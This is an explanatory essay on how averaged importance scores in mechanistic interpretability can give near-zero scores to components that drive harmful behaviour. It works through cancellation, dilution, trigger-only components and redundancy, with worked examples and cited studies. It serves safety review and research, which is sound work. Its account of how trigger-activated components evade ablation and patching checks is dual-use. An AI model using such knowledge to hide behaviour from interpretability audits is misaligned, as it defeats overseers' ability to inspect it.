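# When averaged importance scores hide model components that drive dangerous behaviour

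## How importance scores for components are computed

An importance score estimates how much a component of a neural network contributes to the network's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally, use these scores to choose which components to study closely. A safety reviewer then receives a ranking with a few large scores at the top and a long tail near zero. Whether the reviewer can ignore the tail depends on what the scores measure, and nearly all of them are averages of some kind.

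A component here means any part of the network that a researcher can alter separately, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), a neuron, a learned feature (a direction in the network's internal values that a second, smaller model has picked out) or a piece of a weight matrix. The number of components depends on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied language models with between 234 and 1,188 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between rounds of attention). Counting single neurons instead gave between 229,376 and 350,208. Nobody can inspect that many parts by hand, so researchers need a rule for discarding most of them, and the obvious one is a cut-off on an importance score.

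To compute an importance score, a researcher first needs a number to explain. For a language model this is often the logit difference, the raw score the model gives one candidate next word minus the raw score it gives another. The researcher also needs a *baseline*, the value that replaces a component or input when it is treated as absent. A *coalition* is the set of other components left intact while the researcher measures one component's contribution. The *reference distribution* is the set of inputs over which the final score is averaged. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the versions of these methods that apply to input features. They concluded that all of them rely on assumptions and that a ranking has meaning only relative to the choices behind it.

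Researchers first developed most of these scores to measure how much each input feature, such as a pixel or word, contributed to a prediction. They later applied the same methods to the network's internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the two families and argue that they differ mainly in what they score and very little in technique.

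### Shapley values

Suppose a company's profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use this picture to introduce the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S comes to work. Employee i's marginal contribution to S is the change in profit when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value is a weighted average of that change over every group that i could join:

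φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the full set of n members and |S| is the size of S. For a network, the members are components, and v(S) is the model's output, accuracy or loss when the components in S run normally and all others are set to their baselines.

The fraction with the factorials is the coalition's weight. With three components, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions has 1/6, and the coalition of both other components has 1/3. With n components, each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. Switching the components on one at a time, recording the change when component i comes on, and averaging over all possible orders gives the same score. The model as it actually runs, with every other component intact, corresponds to just one coalition.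 Its weight is 1/n, which is less than half a percent in a model with 234 components.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the whole network and the network with everything absent. *Symmetry* gives equal scores to two components that contribute identically to every coalition. The *null player* axiom gives a score of zero to a component whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. *Linearity* means that if v is a sum of two quantities, the scores for v are the sums of the scores for each. So if v is accuracy over a thousand test inputs, the Shapley value is the average of a thousand per-input values, which makes it an average over both coalitions and inputs.

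Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the formula to the filters of image-recognition networks (a filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture). To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its mean output over a set of validation images. Their main test case was Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. The network relied on the filters with the highest scores. Removing the top ten cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%, whereas removing twenty random filters made no difference.

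Scores at the bottom of the ranking are less precise. An exact Shapley value for one of 234 components would need 2²³³ coalitions, a number with 71 digits, so in practice everyone estimates it by sampling. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation further by counting a marginal contribution as zero when the coalition is so small that the network has stopped working, and by ending the sampling for a filter once they are confident whether it belongs in the top 100. On a smaller network, the resulting values stayed close to those from plain sampling (R² = 0.975). These shortcuts are sensible for finding the most important filters, which was the aim, but they make the scores most precise near the top-100 cut-off, and a reviewer interested in the lowest-ranked filters would want that precision at the bottom.

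### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses a path where the Shapley value uses coalitions. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly, and it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the point at which one computes it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

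IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The baseline could be a black picture for images or a vector of zeros for text. A one-variable example from the same paper shows why the gradient is averaged along a path. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though f is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full increase in f.

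Integrated gradients satisfies *completeness*, meaning that the scores of all the inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′). Shapley values have a corresponding property, called efficiency, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and Taly give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller of the two on the straight line between those points. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each, because raising either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

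To move from inputs to internal parts, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split the gradient with the chain rule. The conductance of a hidden neuron y is

Cond(y) = Σ over inputs i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

with both derivatives taken at the same points along the path. It measures how much of the integrated-gradients credit flows through y. Completeness now holds layer by layer: the conductances of all the neurons in any one hidden layer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

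### Ablation

Most interpretability work takes a more direct route and simply disables the component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the damage as a gap in expected loss. For a loss L that is zero when two outputs agree, it comes to

Δ = average over inputs x from D of L( M(x; a), M(x) )

where D is the reference distribution, M(x) is the full model's output, and M(x; a) is the output with the value a in place of the component's own activation. The variants differ in the choice of a:

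- Zero ablation sets a to zero.
- Mean ablation sets a to the component's average activation over D.
- Resample ablation draws another input at random from D and uses the component's activation on that input.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant makes Δ smallest, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

The choice of replacement value changes the scores a good deal. According to Li and Janson, a replacement value can hurt the model by deleting information that the component carried, or by "spoofing", which means giving later layers information that is false or that conflicts with everything else they receive. Only the damage from deletion measures importance. Since optimal ablation has the smallest possible gap among methods whose replacement value is independent of the input, any excess over it must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small with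 a standard task in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model must name the recipient. For the median component, the optimal-ablation gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resample-ablation gap and 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap. A cut-off chosen for one kind of ablation therefore cannot be used for another.

Optimal ablation tunes its constant to D, though it seems the cleanest of the four variants. A small gap shows that some fixed value can replace the component on typical inputs from D, but neither this variant nor the other three show what happens on inputs that D omits.

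Ablating one component while the rest run normally measures its marginal contribution to only one coalition, the full set of other components. An ablation score averages this contribution over inputs and ignores every other coalition. It is therefore closer to the deployed model than a Shapley value is, but less informative about components that can substitute for one another.

### Activation patching

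Activation patching takes the replacement value from a prompt that the researcher has chosen for the purpose. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the clean run the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's activation copied over from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that separates the two prompts. With LD for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the score is

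effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

so that 1 means full recovery of the clean answer and 0 means no change. The result is then an average over many prompt pairs. In their experiments on the recipient-naming task, Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted an attention head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. By that rule, whether a head counts as detected depends partly on how large the other heads' effects are.

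One can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that this tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. They add that patching can find only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If the pair swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden, patching will not detect a component that recognises political leaders in general. The findings also cover only the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

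Patching needs a separate run for every component, so large studies often use attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of the same effects. Li and Subramani's version multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by a gradient averaged over points on the straight line between the two inputs. This is an adaptation of integrated gradients. They also ran another estimate, relevance patching, on the same examples. The mean rank correlation between the two sets of component scores was only 0.36, so a component's rank may depend as much on the estimator as on the model.

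### From many effects to one score

Each of these methods measures many separate effects and then combines them.

| Score | What it averages over | Does the sign of each effect survive until the averaging? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | Coalitions, and usually inputs | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, conductance | Points on a path, and often inputs afterwards | Yes |
| Zero, mean and optimal ablation | Inputs | Not if the loss is a distance from the full model's output |
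| Resample ablation | Inputs and replacement values | Not if the loss is a distance from the full model's output |
| Activation patching | Prompt pairs | Yes, with the logit difference |

Let e(z) be a component's effect in case z, where a case may be a coalition, a point on a path, an input or some combination of these. Three common ways to summarize the effects are the signed mean, which is the average of e(z); the mean absolute value, which is the average of |e(z)|; and the maximum, which is the largest |e(z)| in any case. The size of the signed mean is at most the mean absolute value, which is at most the maximum.

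A signed mean can be near zero because every effect is small or because of cancellation between positive and negative effects. Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation. If the mean absolute value is exactly zero, the effect is zero in every case with nonzero probability. But measured scores are hardly ever exactly zero, and a small mean absolute value is much weaker evidence because of dilution. An effect confined to a fraction p of cases contributes only p times its size to the mean, so a mean of m is compatible with effects as large as m/p. Only a small maximum guarantees that the effect is small in every case, but the maximum is the hardest of the three to obtain because a sample can miss the worst case.

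Which effects can cancel depends on when the absolute value is taken. If a researcher computes integrated gradients for each input, drops the signs and then averages over inputs, effects on different inputs can no longer cancel, but effects at different points along each path still can, because the integral is computed before the signs are dropped. The choice of output measure matters in a similar way in patching. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, penalises deviations in either direction but also picks up much variation unrelated to the task.

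Some studies count how often a component ranks highly instead of averaging its scores over inputs. Li and Subramani use this method to choose a task's circuit, the subset of components said to account for the behaviour. They include a component if it ranks in the top 10% on at least half of a thousand examples, though they also tried other cut-offs. A component that ranks at the very top on 400 examples but outside the top 10% on the rest would be excluded.

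### What a score of zero establishes

If altering a component never changes the output, all of these scores are zero, because every e(z) is zero and so is their average. This is the null player axiom for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues have an equivalent axiom for integrated gradients, and Dhamdhere and colleagues prove it for conductance. An accurately computed non-zero score therefore proves that the component affects the output somewhere. A score of zero doesn't prove that the component has no effect, because an average can be zero even when the individual effects are not.

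*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) precisely defines several ways a feature can be irrelevant, called "nulls". The definitions are for input features, but they also apply to components if one treats a component's activation as an input to the rest of the network. The strictest null for a fixed model is the global functional null, under which the output does not depend on the feature anywhere. This means that the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all pairs x and x′ that differ only in that feature, is zero. A local null requires independence only in some neighbourhood of one input, and a pointwise null requires only a zero gradient at that input.

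Raskutti and colleagues separate the null that a method *targets*, which is the kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect, from the null that its zero *identifies*, which is the kind that a score of zero establishes. Sometimes the two coincide, as with the mutual information between a feature and an outcome, which is zero exactly when they are statistically independent. Integrated gradients targets dependence on a feature along the path, but its zero does not identify independence, because slopes of opposite sign can offset each other. The same holds for causal Shapley values, in which v(S) is the expected output after an intervention that sets the features in S. Raskutti and colleagues limit their point to what a zero can prove. They do not claim that cancellation is common in practice, and they know of no general condition that excludes it.

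The null player axiom guarantees a component a Shapley value of zero only if the component adds nothing to any coalition. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is available, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction, yet it earns a positive Shapley value from the coalitions that lack X₃. This kind of error leads a reviewer to waste some time on inspection. Dismissing a component that matters is a more serious error, and the axiom does not rule it out.

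The reviewer wants to establish something close to the global functional null, limited to the inputs and internal states that could arise once the model is in use. A mean-ablation score near zero on a task's prompts shows only that replacing the component's output with its average makes little difference on average across those prompts, with every other component intact.

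## How a component can matter and still score near zero

A large effect can disappear from an averaged score in several ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others. Small invented examples show the arithmetic most clearly, and researchers have measured something similar in a real model for most of them.

### Cancellation across coalitions

Take a model with three components, i, j and k, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose that its tendency to give a harmful answer is

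v = 6 · i · (j − k)

One could picture i as a component that holds dangerous knowledge, j as one that passes the knowledge on to the answer, and k as one that suppresses it. Component i makes a different marginal contribution to each coalition:

| Other components present | What i adds | Weight | Weighted contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| j | +6 | 1/6 | +1 |
| k | −6 | 1/6 | −1 |
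| j and k | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley value of i is the sum of the last column, which is 0. The same calculation gives +3 for j and −3 for k. A reviewer who ranked the three by size would study j and k and skip i, although no harm can occur without i. Ablating i in the intact model would not help either, because i contributes nothing when j and k are both present. (An interaction index would flag i, since its joint effect with j differs from the sum of their separate effects.)

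This zero is dangerous only if the coalition of i and j can arise in practice. Nobody replaces a deployed model's components with their baselines, but an unusual prompt might leave k near its baseline value, or further training might weaken k. If neither happens, the +6 will not occur in the deployed model.

Real components can reverse their effect in this way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2-small on the recipient-naming task, for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The study ablated heads by replacing their outputs with those from prompts that repeat no name. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and hurt by 1.08 when it is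 ablated. If one treats the circuit and the other 118 heads as the two players in a game, the Shapley value of the 118 is the average of +1.44 and −1.08. This is 0.18, or about 5% of the total, even though the group's effect is larger than 1 in size in both situations.

A single head's effect can also change sign. In the study, head L11H2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name into the answer.

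### Cancellation along a path

Integrated gradients can lose an effect at different points on a path. Suppose the output depends on a component's activation x through f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an actual activation of 1. The output is 0 at both ends but reaches 1 at x = 1/2. The gradient is 4 − 8x, so the score is

∫₀¹ (4 − 8x) dx = 4 − 4 = 0

The first half of the path contributes +1 and the second half −1.

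This zero is correct in one sense, since the output is the same at both endpoints, but the output still depends on x. Another input might produce an activation of 1/2, and its score would be 1 because the path from 0 to 1/2 covers only the rising half. This kind of cancellation is therefore most dangerous when the reference inputs all push the component to the same end of its range. Averaging the absolute value of the gradient would give 2 instead of 0, but it would also count rises and falls at intermediate activations that no real input produces.

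Attribution patching can give a score near zero without any cancellation. In its basic form, it estimates a component's effect by multiplying the change in the component's activation by the gradient at the clean activation. This underestimates the effect if the output is flat there and steep further along. Attention weights often respond this way. If only one position's attention score varies, the weight on that position follows the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the score minus a constant. At x = 10, the weight is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is 0.000045. Moving x to −10 lowers the weight by almost exactly 1, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0009.

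*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution patching with real patching on the language model Pythia-12B. Attribution patching gave low estimates for many components with large true effects, especially the keys and queries from which a head computes its attention weights. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, removed many of these errors. Because the fault is in the estimate, a researcher can correct it by running real patching, which is slower. An exact calculation still gives zero for the curve 4x(1 − x), however.

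### Rare effects and dilution

Now suppose that a component lowers the harmful output by 0.01 on 999 prompts and raises it by 9.99 on one. The mean effect is

(999 × (−0.01) + 9.99) / 1,000 = 0

The obvious fix is to take absolute values before averaging. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so effects on different prompts can cancel. For their estimates, they take the absolute value first to make this cancellation less likely. In this example, that changes the score from 0 to about 0.02.

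That is still very small, because dropping the signs stops effects from cancelling but the average still includes the many prompts where the component does little. A component that shifted every prompt by 0.05 would rank higher, even though its largest effect would be 200 times smaller.

So far we have assumed that the reference set includes the rare prompt. If a researcher samples 100 prompts at random from a population in which one in 1,000 has the large effect, the chance of missing every such prompt is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. All 100 measurements are then −0.01, so the mean is also −0.01. Any error bar computed from them would have zero width, and the researcher would have no warning that the sample had missed the rare prompts. If the sample includes one rare prompt, the mean rises to +0.09. A 95% chance of including at least one requires a sample of about 3,000 prompts, or about three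 million if the large effect occurs in one prompt in a million.

### Silent and constant components

A component can also score zero because the experiment never changes its output. A trigger is an input pattern that sets off a behaviour absent on ordinary inputs. Suppose a component outputs 5 when the prompt contains a trigger and 0 on every reference prompt. Its mean over the reference prompts is 0, so mean ablation replaces 0 with 0. Zero ablation does the same, and so does resample ablation, because every other reference prompt also gives 0. Optimal ablation also gives a score of zero, because a constant of 0 reproduces the model's behaviour on these prompts. All four scores are exactly zero, whatever the component does when the trigger appears.

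If the component instead outputs 3 on every reference prompt, three of the four methods replace 3 with 3 and again give a score of zero. Zero ablation replaces 3 with 0 and may do great damage. By Li and Janson's standard, a score of zero is better here, because a constant output carries no information about the input and the damage from removing it is spoofing. That standard is reasonable for explaining behaviour on the reference prompts, but it gives no reason to expect the output to stay at 3 on other prompts.

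Adding the trigger to the reference set makes the silent component detectable, but averaging still heavily dilutes its effect. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the component's mean output rises to 0.005. Mean ablation then replaces its output of 5 on that prompt with 0.005 and barely changes its output on the other 999, so the score is about a thousandth of the damage on the trigger prompt.

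*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a simple example with input features. A model recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are male and good lifters. Among the reference applicants, 90% are male, 50% are good lifters, and every good lifter is male. For a man who lifts well, both features are equally necessary to the recommendation. But when absent features take their values from the reference applicants, as in resample ablation, being male scores 0.05 and lifting scores 0.45. Being male scores low because replacing it with a random applicant's value usually gives "male" again. Because every good lifter is male, this score is half the share of reference applicants who are not male. If that share fell to one in 1,000, the score would be 0.0005, and with an all-male reference set it would be zero, even though the model would be exactly as discriminatory as before.

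Activation patching has the same weakness when a component behaves similarly on the clean and corrupted prompts. The recipient-naming task relies on "induction" heads, which help detect that a name has appeared before. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one of these heads, L5H5, had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads when the corrupted prompt repeated no name. When the corrupted prompt instead swapped the two names, so that both prompts contained a repeated name, L5H5 and the other three induction heads in the same network fell outside the top 26.

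### Redundant components

Suppose the output is 1 if either of two components, a or b, is present. Removing one changes nothing, because the other is enough, so ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero, although removing both destroys the behaviour. The Shapley value avoids this mistake. Component a adds 1 when b is absent and 0 when b is present, for an average of 1/2, and b also gets 1/2.

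This does not make the Shapley value the safer choice in general, because other arrangements defeat it:

| Rule for the output | a's contribution in the intact model | Shapley value of a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if either a or b is present | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 only if both are present | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 if exactly one is present | −1 | 0 |

Under the "exactly one" rule, removing a from the intact model raises the output from 0 to 1, so single ablation detects a's effect but the Shapley value does not. Neither method detects the effect of component i in the earlier example.

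Even with pure redundancy, the Shapley value helps less as the number of copies grows. If a behaviour has a value of 1 and any one of m components is enough to produce it, each component scores 1/m. With a hundred copies, each scores 0.01, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time against a cut-off of 0.05 would discard them all and miss the behaviour.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) separates two forms of redundancy, using terms from the philosophy of causation. In *overdetermination*, several causes operate at once and each would be sufficient alone. In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and a backup acts only if the first one fails. A preempted backup is especially hard to detect because it may do almost nothing in the intact model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a mild case, in which ablating head L10H2 reduced the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact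 model but by 0.31 after they had ablated the name mover heads.

Backups rarely compensate in full. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. Redundancy like this lowers the original's score, but the remaining 30% is usually enough to detect the component.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched each head in both directions, inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run and removing it from a clean one. Inserting the name mover head L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The difference between the two effects, −2.281, is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model, meaning that L9H9 has much less effect when the rest of the model is also working. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked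 between 4th and 12th by insertion, but between 15th and 128th by removal.

Redundancy with the name movers does not seem to explain all such gaps. In further measurements, three of those four backup heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, so their low removal scores must come from some other interaction.

Ranking heads by insertion misses some heads that rank highly by removal. Nine heads pass information about repeated names to later heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by insertion, at 19th. These heads depend on other parts of the model that the corrupted prompt has disrupted, so restoring one of them alone has very little effect. A reviewer who used either ranking alone would dismiss heads that the other places near the top.

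### Opposing direct and indirect effects

Cancellation can also occur within a single component on a single prompt, when its direct and indirect effects oppose each other. In a language model, each component adds its output to the *residual stream*, a running total that every later layer reads and whose final value determines the next word. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output contributes to that final value. Its *indirect effect* is whatever it causes by changing the behaviour of later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes how to separate them. Just before the final step of the corrupted run, the researcher subtracts the component's output from the residual stream and adds its output from the clean run. Later components have already run by then, so any change is the direct effect. Subtracting this from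 the total effect of ordinary patching leaves the indirect effect.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +5 on a harmful answer, and a later component responds by offsetting most of it, for an indirect effect of −4.9. The total effect is 0.1, which patching measures correctly. But anything that disables the later component leaves the full +5. The later component plays the same role here as k in the earlier case of i, j and k.

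Gradient-based estimates can make the total look even smaller. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 2%, it estimates a total of 5 − 4.998 = 0.002 instead of 0.1, which is 50 times too small. Kramár and colleagues identified this as a distinct source of missed components. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values. When the blocked layer is the one that produces the opposing indirect effect, the estimate shows the full direct effect.

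To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst misses that GradDrop had corrected. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that indirect effects cancelled about 92% of the direct effect. The component with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains that miss, two indirect effects must have cancelled each other.

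Some scores measure only the direct effect and so miss components that act through others. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On one pair of answers, the MLP blocks in the last three layers made the largest direct contributions to the score, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. Patching instead gave the largest effects for the MLP blocks of the first two layers, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the attention block of the first layer, at 6.09. These early components had unremarkable direct scores, and the late ones had patching effects near zero. One pair of answers is weak evidence about reward models in general, but it shows that a low direct score does not imply a low total effect.

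### Boolean classifiers and the choice of value function

In the invented examples, it is obvious which components matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a formal standard taken from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

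One of their classifiers has three features, each of which can be 0 or 1. It outputs x₁ if x₃ is 0, and x₂ if x₃ is 1. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. For the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva use the standard *value function*, which assigns each coalition S the average output v(S) over all inputs that agree with the actual input on the features in S. The marginal contributions of x₃ are then 0 to the empty coalition, −1/4 to {x₁}, +1/4 to {x₂} and 0 to {x₁, x₂}. Its Shapley value is 0, while x₁ gets 0.125 and x₂ gets 0.375. This is the same pattern as for component i, and it arises in a function that only switches between two features.

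Huang and Marques-Silva proved that, for every odd number of features from three upwards, there are classifiers in which a relevant feature scores zero. Their construction takes any non-constant function, copies it onto new variables, and adds a feature that selects which copy to use. At an input where both copies output 1, the selecting feature can be relevant and still score zero. The analogue in a network would be a component that routes information between two similar mechanisms. Huang and Marques-Silva also found errors in the other direction, including a four-feature classifier whose only irrelevant feature has the highest score.

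These proofs show that such cases exist but give little indication of how common they are. For five features, they guarantee that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion possible functions. Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as fairly loose, so the true number could be far higher.

The title of their paper traces the fault to Shapley values themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), which the same two researchers wrote a year later with a new co-author, argues that the problem comes entirely from the value function. In its example, a model has two features and the actual input is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 therefore determines the prediction, and x₂ is irrelevant. If the value function is the average output, x₁ contributes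 +1/4 to the empty coalition and −1/4 to {x₂}, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4.

The size of the hidden effect has no limit. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé et al., 2024) gives a general version of this example in which the contributions of x₁ are +α and −α. Changing x₁ alone moves the output by 2α, but its score is 0 for every value of α. The paper also constructs continuous examples with a limit on how steeply the output can change, and shows that smooth examples exist, so the problem is not confined to yes-or-no functions.

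Their replacement value function sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees a sufficiently similar output, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. This holds because fixing another feature can never destroy a guarantee, so no marginal contribution is negative and none can cancel another. The outputs and losses that researchers use as v(S) for network components can rise or fall when a component is added, so contributions can cancel.

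Changing the value function can also change feature rankings in practice. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared the rankings from their own tool with those from SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two tools' top features overlapped by an average of 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and 0.00 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits.

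The new guarantee requires an output to hold for all values of the remaining features. Checking this is infeasible for a complex model, so Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of inputs. A feature that matters only on a rare input can then look irrelevant because the sample missed that input, just as a sample of 100 prompts usually misses a one-in-1,000 case.

Using relevance as a standard for safety also has a problem. In the two-feature example, x₂ is irrelevant at (1, 1), and the corrected score gives it 0. But when x₁ = 0, changing x₂ moves the output from −1/2 to 3/2. The zero is accurate for the prediction at (1, 1), but a reviewer would be wrong to ignore x₂ on other inputs because of it.

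## The view that averages are reliable if taken carefully

One response to these failures is to keep the averages but compute them more carefully. One reason is that testing every component directly is impractical. Kramár and colleagues count about 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and patching them one at a time would take that many runs of the model. But if components' effects roughly add up, most of those effects are tiny, and researchers can fix each known failure, then a careful ranking followed by direct tests of the top candidates should find nearly everything that matters.

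### Evidence that effects roughly add up

If effects were perfectly additive, a component would make the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so its contributions could not cancel out in the average. No real network is perfectly additive, so the reliability of an average depends on how close the network comes.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested this at large scale in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of a model's components and records the output on one example. It repeats this between 50,000 and 200,000 times, then fits a linear regression that gives each component a fixed score. The predicted output for a new subset is the sum of the scores of the components that remain. On three image classifiers with between 2,306 and 82,944 components, these sums correlated highly with the true outputs, and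 the method also worked on language models. Shah and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect this, since the components interact in highly non-linear ways.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports related evidence from language models. It uses a linear decomposition of the network to score each component by its influence on later attention heads and MLP blocks, then removes the component's output from what those later parts receive. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the within-layer correlation between the scores and the resulting damage was between 0.72 and 0.96.

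These results are encouraging, but a high correlation can coexist with the kind of cancellation that worries a safety reviewer. Take the earlier example v = 6 · i · (j − k), and ablate each component independently with a probability of 10%. The best linear fit is

v ≈ 0 · i + 5.4 · j − 5.4 · k

The regression's predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, yet it gives component i a score of exactly zero. A regression coefficient is an average over coalitions, so it can miss the same effects that a Shapley value misses. COAR also predicted the image classifiers' outputs better than a sum of single-component ablation effects, which are the scores most researchers measure.

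The premise that most effects are small seems safer. Kramár and colleagues point to many case studies in which a small part of the network drives a complex behaviour. There is also a mechanical reason to expect small effects from most learned features. In some of the feature sets they cite, only 10 to 20 features are active at any one position in the text, and an inactive feature usually has no effect there. But this also means that a typical feature is inactive on most inputs, so rare effects are normal for features.

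### Attribution patching and AtP*

Attribution patching shows how much care an average can need. For a component n, a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, the estimated effect of patching is

Î(n) = [ n(corrupted) − n(clean) ] · ∂L/∂n

where n(·) is the component's activation on each prompt, L is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two ordinary runs supply the activations, and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) supplies the gradients for every component at once. The importance score is then

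ĉ(n) = average over prompt pairs of | Î(n) |

with the absolute value inside the average.

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by this score and run real patching only on those at the top, which exposes any whose estimate is too high. A component whose estimate is far too low is never patched, so their improved method, AtP*, targets two causes of underestimates.

The first is the saturated attention described earlier. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from one position with keys from the others. To score a query, AtP* compares the corrupted prompt's query with the clean keys and recomputes the attention weights exactly. It then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. It handles keys in a similar way. In the earlier example, where the score moves from 10 to −10, this gives the correct fall in attention of almost 1 instead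 of 0.0009. The extra computation is less than two ordinary runs of the model.

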